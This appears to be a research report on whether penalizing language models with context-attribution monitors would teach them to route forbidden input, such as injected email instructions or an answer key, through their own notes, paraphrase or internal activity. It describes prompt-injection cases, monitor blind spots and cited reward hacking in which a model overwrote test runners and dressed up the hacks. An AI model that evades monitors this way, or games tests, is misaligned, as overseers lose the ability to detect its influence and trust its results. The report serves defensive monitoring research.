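# Could training against attribution monitors teach language models indirect routes of influence?

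## What attribution monitors measure and how a penalty would use them

An attribution monitor estimates how much particular parts of a language model's input contributed to its output, and flags any part that contributed when it should not have. People are interested in these monitors largely because of AI agents, programs in which a language model reads emails, web pages or files and then takes actions such as sending a message. Strangers can write to an inbox or post text on a web page, and that text can change what the agent does.

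A developer with a working monitor could use it in training as well as for flagging. The developer would lower the model's reward whenever the monitor's score rises, hoping that the model stops using the forbidden material. But the model might instead learn to keep using the material by a route the monitor scores low, such as restating it in its own notes and then working from the notes. In this report, laundering means that the forbidden material's score falls while its overall effect on the output stays about the same. Whether a penalty would cause laundering depends partly on what the scores measure.

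### How text in the context reaches the output

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model processes everything so far (the context, the user's request, and whatever it has already written) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, the paper that introduced context attribution as a problem, write the rule like this:

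y_i ~ P( · | C, Q, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

Here C is the context, Q the request and y_i the i-th token of the output. Multiplying the token probabilities gives P(Y|C), the probability of the whole output Y. (The notation omits Q because the request never changes in what follows.) These products get very small, so their logarithms are easier to work with.

Instructions and data share one token stream (Shkolnikov 2026, *Composable Trust for Language Models*), and nothing in the procedure separates them. For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to a mailbox to summarize the morning's five emails. The fourth comes from an unknown sender and contains an instruction to forward the payroll file to an outside address. If the assistant writes its summary and then issues a command to forward the file, the attack has worked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and *Influence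 Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues 2026) cites EchoLeak as an example from a production system.

Each email is a context span, a marked stretch of the text the model receives, and so is the single sentence about the payroll file. That sentence is a forbidden span only with respect to some outputs. It can legitimately affect the summary, since a good summary might mention that the fourth email asks for a file, but it should not affect whether the model outputs a forwarding command. Shkolnikov's trust model makes a similar distinction, allowing a less trusted source to inform an answer but not to override a more trusted one.

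### Scoring a span

An attribution score estimates how much a span causally contributed to an output. A monitor has to measure this causal contribution, whereas a citation identifies text that supports the output. For example, a model can misread a news article and state something false, so that the article caused the statement but doesn't support it.

The most direct way to find it is to delete the span and look at what changes. The leave-one-out score is the resulting drop in the output's log-probability:

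a(S,Y) = log P(Y|C) − log P(Y|C without S)

In the mailbox example, Y is the forwarding command and S is the fourth email. Once the model has produced the command, software removes the email, runs the model on the shortened context and the same command, and records the probability the model now gives the command. The model generates no new text in this step. Suppose the command had probability 0.6 with the email and 0.0006 without it. The ratio is 1,000, and the score is its natural logarithm, 6.9, which is high. Deleting a newsletter about the office car park would leave the probability near 0.6, so the newsletter's score would be near zero. A score is negative when the span made the output less likely.

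To score one statement inside a longer output, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold fixed everything the model wrote before it, which matters a great deal for laundering. If the assistant had first written "next step: send payroll file to the outside address", that note would stay in the text after the email was removed.

Leave-one-out is simple but can be slow. As Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, point out, scoring every source in a context takes one forward pass (one run of the model over the text) per source, plus one for the full context. If the five emails hold 60 sentences, that means 61 passes. AttriBoT cuts the bill with some engineering:

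- It stores intermediate results for the text before the deleted span, which saves about half the computation in theory and gave a 1.6-fold speedup in practice.
- It deletes whole paragraphs first, and goes down to sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered.
- It lets a small model stand in for a large one. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those of its 70-billion-parameter relative.

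Combinations of these tricks ran more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and stayed closer to the exact scores than earlier methods did.

Leave-one-out also misses the influence of repeated content. Suppose the second email carries the same instruction as the fourth. Deleting either one leaves the other in place, so the command stays likely and both emails score near zero, even though together they fully explain the command.

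ContextCite handles this better because it deletes random combinations of sentences, keeping or dropping each sentence with equal probability. For each combination, it computes the probability p of the original output and converts it to log(p/(1−p)), which isn't limited to the range between 0 and 1. It then fits a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present, using the lasso, which pushes most weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its attribution score. A quarter of the random deletions would remove both copies of the payroll instruction, so each copy would be assigned roughly half of their joint effect instead of nothing.

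ContextCite requires between 32 and 256 forward passes per output. In one of the paper's examples, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested it on handwritten and machine-optimized prompt injections, and it ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. That is encouraging for a monitor, but nobody had trained the models in these tests to keep their ContextCite scores down.

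Gradient scores estimate a span's influence without deleting it. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient gives the rate at which log P(Y|C) would change if those numbers changed slightly. A span's score is the sum of the absolute values of these rates across its tokens. Computing the scores takes one forward pass and one backward pass, the same computation that training uses to work out how to adjust a model, and requires much more memory than a forward pass alone. Because the rates describe only small changes, they approximate the effect of removing a whole span, and gradient scores did worse than ContextCite in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests.

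The scores that take the least computation come from attention weights. Modern language models contain hundreds of components called attention heads. For each new token, every head divides a fixed total weight among the earlier tokens and draws information from them in proportion. Averaged over all heads, these weights are an inconsistent guide to what the model used. In the ContextCite tests, they came close to the best scores for Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly for Phi-3-mini.

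Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that some attention heads track influence much better than others. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient per head. It scores a span by multiplying each head's attention weight on the span by that head's coefficient and adding the results. Learning the coefficients uses 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, or about 64,000 forward passes, and is done once. After that, scoring an output takes less than half the time of a single forward pass, with accuracy comparable to methods that run many deletions per output. The paper also uses AT2 to attribute a reasoning model's final answers to its own written thoughts, so a monitor of this type could score the assistant's notes as well as the emails.

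Outsiders can compute few of these scores. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model is available only through a company's interface, users usually can't see its attention weights or full probabilities. A developer training its own model has access to both.

### From a flag to a penalty

A modest use of a score is to stop an action when the score exceeds a threshold, which leaves the model unchanged. Several research systems for agents did something like this in 2026: *CausalArmor* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to decide when to trigger a defense, *AttriGuard* (2026) checks each tool call before it runs, and *AgentSentry* (2026) tracks scores over a short window and repairs the agent's state so work can continue. It is unclear how many companies run anything similar in production.

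Ahad and colleagues isolated a weakness that an attribution score has even as a flag. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the other the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The transfer is the same in both, and equally authorized. In all 24 matched cases, moving the needed value from the user's request to the tool result shifted a leave-one-out signal toward the region that suggests an attack. On average, this shifted the signal more than making the action unauthorized, for example by paying Mallory instead of Alice. No threshold could pass all the authorized actions without missing most of the unauthorized ones. If a developer turned this signal into a penalty and treated all tool results as forbidden, the model would lose reward for looking up an account number it was allowed to use.

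A developer can use the score in training by making it part of the reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and an update to the model's parameters makes responses with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to do whatever earns reward, even if the developer didn't intend it. Rewards routinely include penalties. For example, the reward for a calculus problem in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 when the reasoning goes in circles without reaching the answer and 0.5 when the final answer lacks the required format.

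An attribution penalty would fit into the same slot:

r = r_task − λ·a(S,Y)

The task reward r_task measures how well the model did its job, a(S,Y) is the attribution score of the forbidden span, and λ is the weight on that score. Suppose a grader looks only at the summary and gives 1 for a good one. Without the penalty, an assistant that summarizes well and then forwards the payroll file earns 1, the same as one that stops after the summary. With λ = 0.1 and the earlier score of 6.9, the assistant that forwards the file earns 1 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.31.

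A quirk of the formula gives the assistant that stops a reward slightly above 1. The malicious email made stopping less likely, so stopping has a negative score (about −0.9 on these numbers), and subtracting it adds a small bonus. A developer could set negative scores to zero, or square the score to penalize influence in either direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses squaring in a related setting.

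Compute is less of an obstacle than the figures above suggest, because the penalty needs a score only for the forbidden span, not for all 60 sentences. With leave-one-out, that adds about one forward pass per response. Two other choices seem to matter more.

One choice is which model computes the score. A small stand-in for the large model takes little compute, but Liu and colleagues validated theirs against large models that were not changing. Once training changes the large model, nothing ensures that the stand-in's scores will still be accurate for it.

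The other is whether the score enters training only as a number attached to each response, or as a formula through which the update can adjust the model's internals directly. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared the two using a different kind of monitor, a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on number puzzles and used the probe to penalize it for opening a file that gave away the target. Both versions nearly stopped the model from opening the file. But when the update could pass through the probe, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, barely better than chance. When the score was only a number, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A developer who wants the monitor to keep working after training would presumably start by using the score only as a number.

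With either choice, the reward depends on the forbidden span only through a(S,Y) and whatever the task reward picks up. A model can therefore get a low attribution score either by ignoring the email or by using it through an indirect route that the monitor misses.

### What researchers have tried

As of December 2026, searches of the preprint server arXiv turned up no experiment that trains a language model against a context-attribution penalty and then tests for laundering. A company may have run one privately, or someone may have published one elsewhere. The searches did find related experiments, each of which differs from this design in one respect.

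Some papers train how models handle context but do not penalize influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to report correctly which supplied information they used. On one benchmark, when a passage had made no difference, an untrained model still credited it 65% of the time. Training reduced this to between 21% and 38%. *Heads of Security* (2026) trains gates on the attention heads to reduce the effect of injected instructions, but its objective does not include an attribution score.

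In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a deletion score for the opposite purpose. They wanted the model to cite the sentences its answer depended on, so they rewarded citations that were enough to support the answer by themselves and whose removal made the answer less likely. The citations that scored best also tended to be longer, so training on them directly risked teaching the model simply to cite more text. To offset the difference in length, the team added random nearby citations to the lower-scoring examples. This is a small case, but it shows that optimizing for a deletion score can encourage a shortcut.

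*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to lower an attribution score, as a penalty based on an attribution monitor would. However, its score concerns training data, and the aim is to make a model forget what it learned from a particular data owner. A classifier produces the score by reading the finished response and predicting whose data it resembles. A response can therefore lower the score just by looking different, and the score doesn't measure what effect a span in the context had.

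The closest experiment is another one by Fel and colleagues, who add a squared attribution score to the training loss. They attribute the output to a concept, represented as a direction in the model's internal activity, rather than to a stretch of text. They first tested this on an image classifier that had to tell landbirds from waterbirds, when every landbird in the training set appeared on land and every waterbird on water. Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied on the background and had 51.6% accuracy on its worst group of test images. The penalties raised that to between 93% and 97.7%.

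Those figures come from training runs that recalculated the background direction every 100 steps. When the direction stayed fixed, the network switched to encoding the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. This looks a lot like the beginning of laundering, although it happened inside the network rather than in text.

The team then studied sycophancy in language models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, measuring how often a model abandons its answer when the user pushes back. Training on pairs of better and worse replies normally makes these models more sycophantic. A penalty based on gradients kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and preserved nearly all the gains in ability from that training. Several other forms of the penalty failed.

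This is evidence that an attribution penalty can change a model's behavior, not just its score on the monitor, because the sycophancy test was separate from that score. It is much weaker evidence about the mailbox. Other models wrote the replies in the training pairs in advance, so the training never rewarded a model for writing its own notes and then acting on them.

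## Direct and indirect influence of a context span

Between reading the five emails and acting on them, an assistant often writes notes for itself, such as a plan, a list of findings, or a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). The malicious email can therefore affect the forwarding command directly, if the model draws on the email while writing the command, or indirectly, if the model draws on notes it wrote after reading the email. A leave-one-out score on the command measures only the direct influence.

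### Three arrows

Call the malicious instruction S, the final output Y, and the intermediate tokens T. Intermediate tokens are everything the model writes between reading the context and giving its final output. The causal graph has three arrows:

S → T  T → Y  S → Y

An arrow from one item to another means that changing the first, with everything else fixed, can change the second. The graph leaves out the user's request and the other emails because they stay the same throughout.

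Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, worked out how to define the influence that travels along each route. Write S = 1 when the instruction is in the context and S = 0 when it is gone. Let T₁ be the notes the model writes with the instruction present, and T₀ the notes it writes without it. Y(s, t) is the output for a given context and given notes, equal to 1 if the model forwards the file and 0 if it doesn't. E stands for the average over the model's random draws. Then:

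- Total influence = E[Y(1, T₁)] − E[Y(0, T₀)]
- Direct influence = E[Y(1, T₁)] − E[Y(0, T₁)]
- Indirect influence = E[Y(0, T₁)] − E[Y(0, T₀)]

Total influence compares two ordinary runs, one with the instruction and one without it. The other two quantities use a hybrid, Y(0, T₁), in which the instruction is gone but the notes are those of a model that had read it. This never happens in normal use. Software can easily create it, though, by deleting the instruction and leaving the notes in place, and a leave-one-out score does exactly that. The hybrid term cancels when you add direct and indirect influence, so the two always sum to the total. (Leave-one-out scores use log-probabilities, so they don't add up this neatly, but they make the same comparison.)

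Pearl's standard "natural direct effect" differs slightly, because it holds T at T₀, the notes the model would have written without the instruction. The direct and indirect effects then add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its usual level of zero does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. Giving the aspirin without the drug presumably does nothing either, so the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

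In the mailbox example, suppose the assistant's note reads "do what the fourth email asks." If the email is deleted, the note refers to something that is no longer there, so the forwarding command becomes very unlikely and the leave-one-out score is high. If the note instead reads "send payroll file to the outside address," the model can act on it without the email. So a note can hide the email's influence from the monitor only if it contains enough of the instruction to replace the email.

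Whether direct or total influence matters more depends on the purpose. Pearl discusses hiring discrimination cases, where courts ask about the direct effect of an applicant's sex and leave aside any effect through qualifications. A developer worried about prompt injection should care about total influence, since the payroll file leaves the company whether the injected text influences the model's output directly or indirectly.

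These quantities are also much easier to measure in language models than in people. As Pearl points out, researchers can rarely observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. A developer, however, can rerun a model from any point in its text as often as the budget allows.

### A one-bit example

Suppose the assistant writes a single note that either includes an instruction to forward the file (T = 1) or doesn't (T = 0). The note matches S with probability 0.95. The assistant then bases its action only on the note, and the action matches the note with probability 0.9.

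Suppose that in one run the instruction was present, the note said to forward the file, and the assistant forwarded it. Given that note, the command has probability 0.9. If software then deletes the email but leaves the note, the probability is still 0.9, so the leave-one-out score is log(0.9/0.9) = 0.

Now let the model write everything again:

P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

P(Y = 1 | S = 0) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

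The instruction raises the chance of forwarding the file by 72 percentage points. Pearl's formula for the indirect effect gives the same figure, so all of the influence is indirect. The formula keeps S at 0, multiplies the chance of forwarding given each possible note by how much the instruction changes the probability of that note, and adds the results: 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.05) + 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.95) = 0.72.

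The zero score depends on which tokens the monitor scores. If it scores the note as well as the command, it computes the probability that the model would write both. This probability is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 with the instruction and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 without it.

| What the monitor does | Probability with and without S | Score (log of the ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the command and keeps the note fixed | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 |
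| Scores the note and the command together | 0.855 and 0.045 | 2.94 |
| Has the model write everything again, then scores the command | 0.86 and 0.14 | 1.82 |

Scoring every generated token catches too much. Suppose the assistant writes "the fourth email asks for the payroll file, which I should ignore" and then stops. This note would also be very unlikely without the email, so it could score as high as a note that leads to the theft. The score shows that the email affected the text, but not whether it affected the action.

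Deletion does catch one kind of hidden influence. Rerunning the model without the email recomputes the model's internal activity at the positions of the notes, which removes any information about the email that the model had stored there but not written in words. A score based only on attention from the command's tokens to the email can miss this influence.

### Restoring the missing path

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that a family of context-attribution methods discards the influence between generated tokens. These methods, which they call row attribution, score each generated token against everything before it, including the model's own earlier text. They then set the scores on the model's own text to zero and add up the rest. If a command depended mostly on a note the model had written earlier, row attribution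 would discard most of the explanation for that command.

Their alternative, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), keeps those scores. It usually works with sentences, to save computation, and fills a table with the influence of every earlier sentence on every generated one. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its sum, so that the influences on any generated sentence add up to 1. The resulting matrix A contains only direct influences. CAGE then computes

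Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

Here Y is a matrix of total influences, not the model's output, and I is the identity matrix. A² adds up every path with one sentence in between, A³ every path with two, and so on. The series ends because text can influence only what comes after it.

For the mailbox, suppose the command draws 0.05 of its influence from the email and 0.95 from the assistant's note. The note draws 0.9 from the email and 0.1 from the user's request. Row attribution gives the email 0.05. CAGE adds the path through the note:

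0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.905

The remaining 0.095 goes to the user's request. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the command under CAGE but not under row attribution.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into math word problems and measured coverage, meaning how many of the necessary sentences received a fair share of the credit for the final answer. CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average and by up to 134%, and it scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gains were largest when the underlying method replaces text, as a leave-one-out monitor does. For example, replacing sentences one at a time on Qwen 3 4B gave a coverage of 0.191 with row attribution and 0.442 with CAGE. With gradient-based methods, the gains were small, and CAGE lowered coverage in a few cases.

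They also ranked the prompt sentences by score, removed them in that order, and tracked how fast the probability of the original output fell. A faster fall means the ranking placed the sentences that mattered nearer the top. CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 of these comparisons. The average improvement was 11% on the fact-retrieval and long-context tasks and 16% on the math problems.

CAGE depends on some strong assumptions, which Walker and Ewetz acknowledge. One is that influence is never negative, so if the email made a sentence less likely, CAGE sets that effect to zero. When they allowed negative values, signs flipped along the paths and some totals grew extremely large. Normalizing each row also turns the scores into shares. A score of 0.905 means that the email gets 90.5% of the credit for the command, but it doesn't measure how much less likely the command would be without the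 email.

The linearity assumption seems more worrying for a monitor. CAGE multiplies the email's influence on the note by the note's influence on the output, even if the two concern different content. For example, the note might read "ignore the fourth email's request; the budget meeting is at 3pm," and the summary might give the time of the meeting. CAGE would still give the email some credit for the summary, even though the email shaped only the half of the note that the summary didn't use. CAGE is better than row attribution at finding where influence could have traveled, but it can't confirm that the influence reached the output.

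### An instruction that survives in the agent's reasoning

*CausalArmor*, a defense from researchers at Google and Seoul National University, provides evidence that the indirect route occurs in ordinary agents.

The defense runs a check whenever an agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message, writing a file or executing code. It treats each tool result as an untrusted span and computes leave-one-out scores for all of these spans and for the user's request. An agent normally sends a message because the user asked it to, so the request should have the most influence. In a successful attack, the request's score falls toward zero while the score of one tool result jumps. The researchers call this a dominance shift. The defense flags a span S when

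a(S,Y)/|Y| > a(U,Y)/|Y| − τ

where U is the user's request, |Y| is the number of tokens in the scored text, and τ is an adjustable margin. At the default, τ = 0, it flags any tool result with more influence than the request. Raising τ flags more of them.

The scored text Y includes both the tool call and the reasoning the agent wrote in the current step. Reasoning from earlier steps stays in the context. In the one-bit example, the check scores a note the agent has just written but holds fixed a note from three steps ago.

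A smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, computes all the scores in one batch to save time. If the check flags a tool result, another model rewrites it to remove instructions but keep the facts. The software then replaces all of the agent's reasoning after the flagged result with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again.

CausalArmor worked well on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 injection tasks across banking, Slack, travel and workspace agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, it cut the standard attack's success rate from 32.47% to 0.62%. The team added two attacks that imitate system notices and error messages, and CausalArmor cut their success rates from 12.01% to 0.42% and from 7.06% to 0.40%. Another defense, PromptArmor, was about as secure against the standard attack, but harmless tasks took 2.44 times as long as with no defense, compared with 1.30 times for CausalArmor. CausalArmor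 made stronger agents complete fewer harmless tasks. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the share fell from 89.44% to 82.47%.

DoomArena is a harder test because the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites database entries to suit it. On its 115 retail tasks, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%.

In the most relevant result, leaving the agent's earlier reasoning in place raised the average attack success rate against CausalArmor from 0.29% to 1.75% across models and attacks. The rewriting step removed instructions from the flagged tool results, but the agent could still read what it had written about them. These agents had not been trained to keep an attribution score low.

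One of the paper's cases shows how this happens. A user asks a banking agent to read a file called "landlord-notices.txt" and follow its instructions. The real notice says that the rent will go up by 100. An attacker has added a message claiming that the file is in preview mode, and that to unlock the rest, the agent must send money to a certain account and include the bank details of someone the user recently had pizza with. The defense removes this message, but by then the agent has written in its reasoning that it must make the payment to unlock the file. It looks up the user's recent transactions, finds the bank details, and sends the money. When the defense also removes the reasoning, the agent goes back to the rent and looks up the user's scheduled payments.

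Cleaning the tool result but keeping the reasoning comes close to the hybrid Y(0, T₁), and removing the reasoning too comes closer to Y(0, T₀). The gap of 1.46 percentage points is therefore a rough estimate of the average indirect influence in these tests. It is small, and the paper gives no error bars for it. Most attacks failed even when the old reasoning was kept, so these agents usually didn't carry the attacker's goal forward by themselves.

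Indirect influence also weakens the paper's theoretical guarantee. The paper proves that the probability of a successful attack is at most

N × M × exp(−(β + γ))

for a task with N steps and M possible malicious actions. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the correct action once the untrusted text is gone, on a log-probability scale, and γ is the extra preference that comes from cleaning that text. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the bound is about 1.7%. But the proof assumes that β is positive. If the agent's notes already tell it to send the money, deleting the untrusted text may leave it preferring the malicious action. Then β is negative and the guarantee no longer applies. The researchers give this as one reason to remove the reasoning.

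The same paper reports that attacks spread over several turns mostly didn't evade the check, although the agent's notes could have replaced the original text as the source of influence. One piece of untrusted text usually still had a large direct influence on the final action, which the researchers call a causal bottleneck. They accept that an attacker could in theory spread the influence so thinly that no single span stands out. The bottleneck also might not survive training against the score, because these agents had no incentive to rely on their notes instead of the original text.

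### When written steps affect the answer

A note can carry influence only if the model later uses it. Text is load-bearing if the model needs its content to produce the output, and much of what models write doesn't seem to be load-bearing.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off models' reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence. Confidence usually jumped in a single step. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. They call the sentence where confidence jumps the commitment boundary, and they call the reasoning after it epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The text after the boundary often reads as if the model is carefully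 questioning or verifying its answer.

To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math problems. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but only 61% of the time when they altered 20% of the numbers before it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model could still read the intact early reasoning in the first case but had no later reasoning to help it recover in the second. Still, the difference is large and suggests that the model's answer depended on the early text.

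These results come from problems where reasoning was necessary, since the team discarded those the model could already answer correctly without it. The team also didn't test agents that use tools. An agent may take many actions in one task, and a sentence that has no effect on its next action could affect a later one.

Forcing an immediate answer can also miss sentences that matter because of what they lead to. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts toward the wrong answer, 20. In its thirteenth sentence it decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to the right answer, 19. If you make the model answer right after that sentence, it still gets the answer wrong, so the sentence looks useless.

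Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model continue 100 times from each point, with and without a given sentence, and compared the final answers. This measures the sentence's total influence. Across 20 solutions to 10 hard math problems, sentences where the model made plans or reconsidered earlier steps had more influence than those where it recalled facts or did calculations. For the mailbox, this suggests that "I'll deal with the fourth email's request first" could matter more than a sentence copying out the address.

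They also measured direct influence between sentences, by blocking all attention to one sentence and checking how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The average correlation between the direct and total measures was only 0.20. It was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less room for indirect effects. Some of the disagreement is noise, and some may arise because blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. But the pattern is what you'd expect if much of the influence passes through intermediate text, which is a reason not to treat a low direct score as evidence of low total influence.

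A model's direct use of its prompt also changes as it reasons. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttriCoT, which removes each part of the prompt and each reasoning step in turn, then fits a linear model of how these removals change the probability of every later step. The reasoning text otherwise stays fixed, so the scores describe direct influence. On grade-school math problems, AttriCoT's rankings were 3% to 19% better than those from the best version of the attention-blocking method in *Thought Anchors*, judged by how much the probability of later steps fell when the researchers removed the top-ranked text.

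Wei and colleagues found that models relied heavily on the prompt in their first few steps and then less as they built on their own text. Reliance rose again later, usually peaking between 50% and 80% of the way through the output. They think the models were returning to the question to check their answers, but they haven't confirmed this. If agents do the same with emails, a monitor has a good chance of catching an email's influence when the agent rereads it. The chance is much lower if the agent reads the email once and then works only from its notes.

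A developer who searches the notes for the forbidden instruction can miss its indirect influence, because a model's written reasoning may not mention what changed its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) had small models answer multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint toward an option the model had not chosen, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time.

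That could mean that the hint acted directly and the reasoning had no effect on the answer. To find out, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with three dots in the cases that didn't mention the hint. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. They then applied Pearl's definitions to the hint, the reasoning and the answer, and found that reasoning that never mentioned the hint could still carry part of the hint's influence. The hint may have led the model to make a different argument, which led to a different answer. Similarly, an assistant's notes could pass on the effect of a malicious email without containing any of its words.

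## When a penalty favours an indirect route over giving up the influence

Training against an attribution score reinforces any change that lowers the score. The model could stop using the forbidden span, which is what the developer wants. But at least four other changes can lower the score while leaving the span's total influence roughly unchanged.

### Five ways for a score to fall

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on math problems, and a file in its working folder happens to contain the answer key. The key is a forbidden span with respect to the final answer. Without a penalty, the assistant reads the key and copies the answer. A penalty could change this in several ways:

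| What the assistant does | Attribution score | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Stops using the key | Falls | Falls |
| Writes the answer in its notes, then works from the notes | Falls if the monitor holds the notes fixed | About the same |
| Puts the key's content into other words | Falls if the monitor matches text | About the same |
| Carries the answer in internal activity instead of looking back at the key | Falls if the monitor reads only attention to the key | About the same |
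| Uses the key as before, but the score no longer tracks this use | Falls | About the same |

The case in the fourth row could arise if the model picks up the answer from the key while writing a harmless phrase such as "let me think about this", then uses its internal activity at those words to produce the final answer. Attention from the final answer to the key would then be low, but a leave-one-out score would still detect the key's influence.

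Leave-one-out is subject to the distortion in the last row because it is the logarithm of a ratio. In the mailbox example, the forwarding command had probability 0.6 with the malicious email and 0.0006 without it, for a score of 6.9. If training raised the probability without the email to 0.06, the score would fall to 2.3, but the email would still make the theft 54 percentage points more likely, compared with 60 before. The assistant would also be more dangerous, because it would try to forward the payroll file from 6% of clean mailboxes.

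Something similar happens with other monitors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that runs the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the grading. A larger language model judged each response and triggered a penalty when it spotted a hack. The small model mostly went on hacking, but it added material that made the hacks look more legitimate. Explanations after the code rose from 5% to 29% of hacks, and printouts of labeled test cases from 5% to 21%. Each of these additions correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they probably account for a small part of its failure.

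### Why rewording fools some monitors and not others

A monitor that searches the output for the span's words is easy to beat by accident, since language models paraphrase all the time. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives a chain of summaries in which "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security." A keyword filter for the confidential name would lose track after the first step. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* defines this as semantic laundering: a rewrite keeps the meaning but drops the security label attached to it. (In this example the last sentence has arguably lost the secret too, which a definition in terms of labels doesn't register.)

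Unlike text matching, deleting the span and regenerating everything doesn't depend on wording. If the answer key contains 19 and the assistant writes "one less than twenty," no text matches. But without the key, the assistant has nothing to paraphrase, so it is less likely to give the answer in any wording.

This also works when the span leaves no words behind. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a poisoned search result that tells an agent to submit everything it finds to an outside address before running any code. The agent then calls a different tool from the one it would normally use. Their auditing system, NeuroTaint, first looks for content from the source, including paraphrases. If it finds none, it tests whether the agent would still have made the call with the source altered or removed. On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built themselves, NeuroTaint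 scored 0.928 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 0.522 for a system that tracks labels and known paths between tools.

Rewording its notes can still help a model launder influence if the monitor leaves those notes in place. The monitor also has to compare what the outputs do rather than their wording, because two runs of the same model rarely use the same words even when nothing has changed.

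### The argument and its arithmetic

The prediction that a penalty will cause laundering depends on five premises:

1. Using the forbidden span raises the task reward.
2. Another route to the same output gets a lower score.
3. Training tries this route often enough to reinforce it.
4. The route earns more than not using the span.
5. Nobody corrects the monitor before the route becomes established.

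Some simple arithmetic shows how they fit together. Scale the attribution score so that direct use of the span scores 1, and measure reward relative to an assistant that ignores the span. Let g be the reward gained by using the span and λ the weight on the penalty. Let α be the share of the score that survives on the indirect route, and c the route's extra cost, such as longer notes or copying mistakes. With g = 0.4, λ = 0.5 and c = 0.05:

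| Option | Reward | If α = 0.1 | If α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the span directly | g − λ | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Use it indirectly | g − λα − c | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Ignore it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Laundering wins easily when the monitor misses most of the indirect influence. The break-even point is α = (g − c)/λ = 0.7, so on these numbers even an imperfect monitor makes ignoring the span the better option, as long as it detects more than 70% of the original score on the indirect route.

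A developer might instead try a heavier penalty. With α = 0.1, direct use earns the most if λ is below about 0.06, the indirect route earns the most if λ is between there and 3.5, and ignoring the span earns the most only if λ is above 3.5. At λ = 0.5, the developer would see direct use disappear and might conclude that the penalty was heavy enough, but it would have to be seven times heavier before ignoring the span earned the most. If α is zero, as in the earlier one-bit example, no penalty is heavy enough.

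### When the span is worthless, or the monitor has no blind spot

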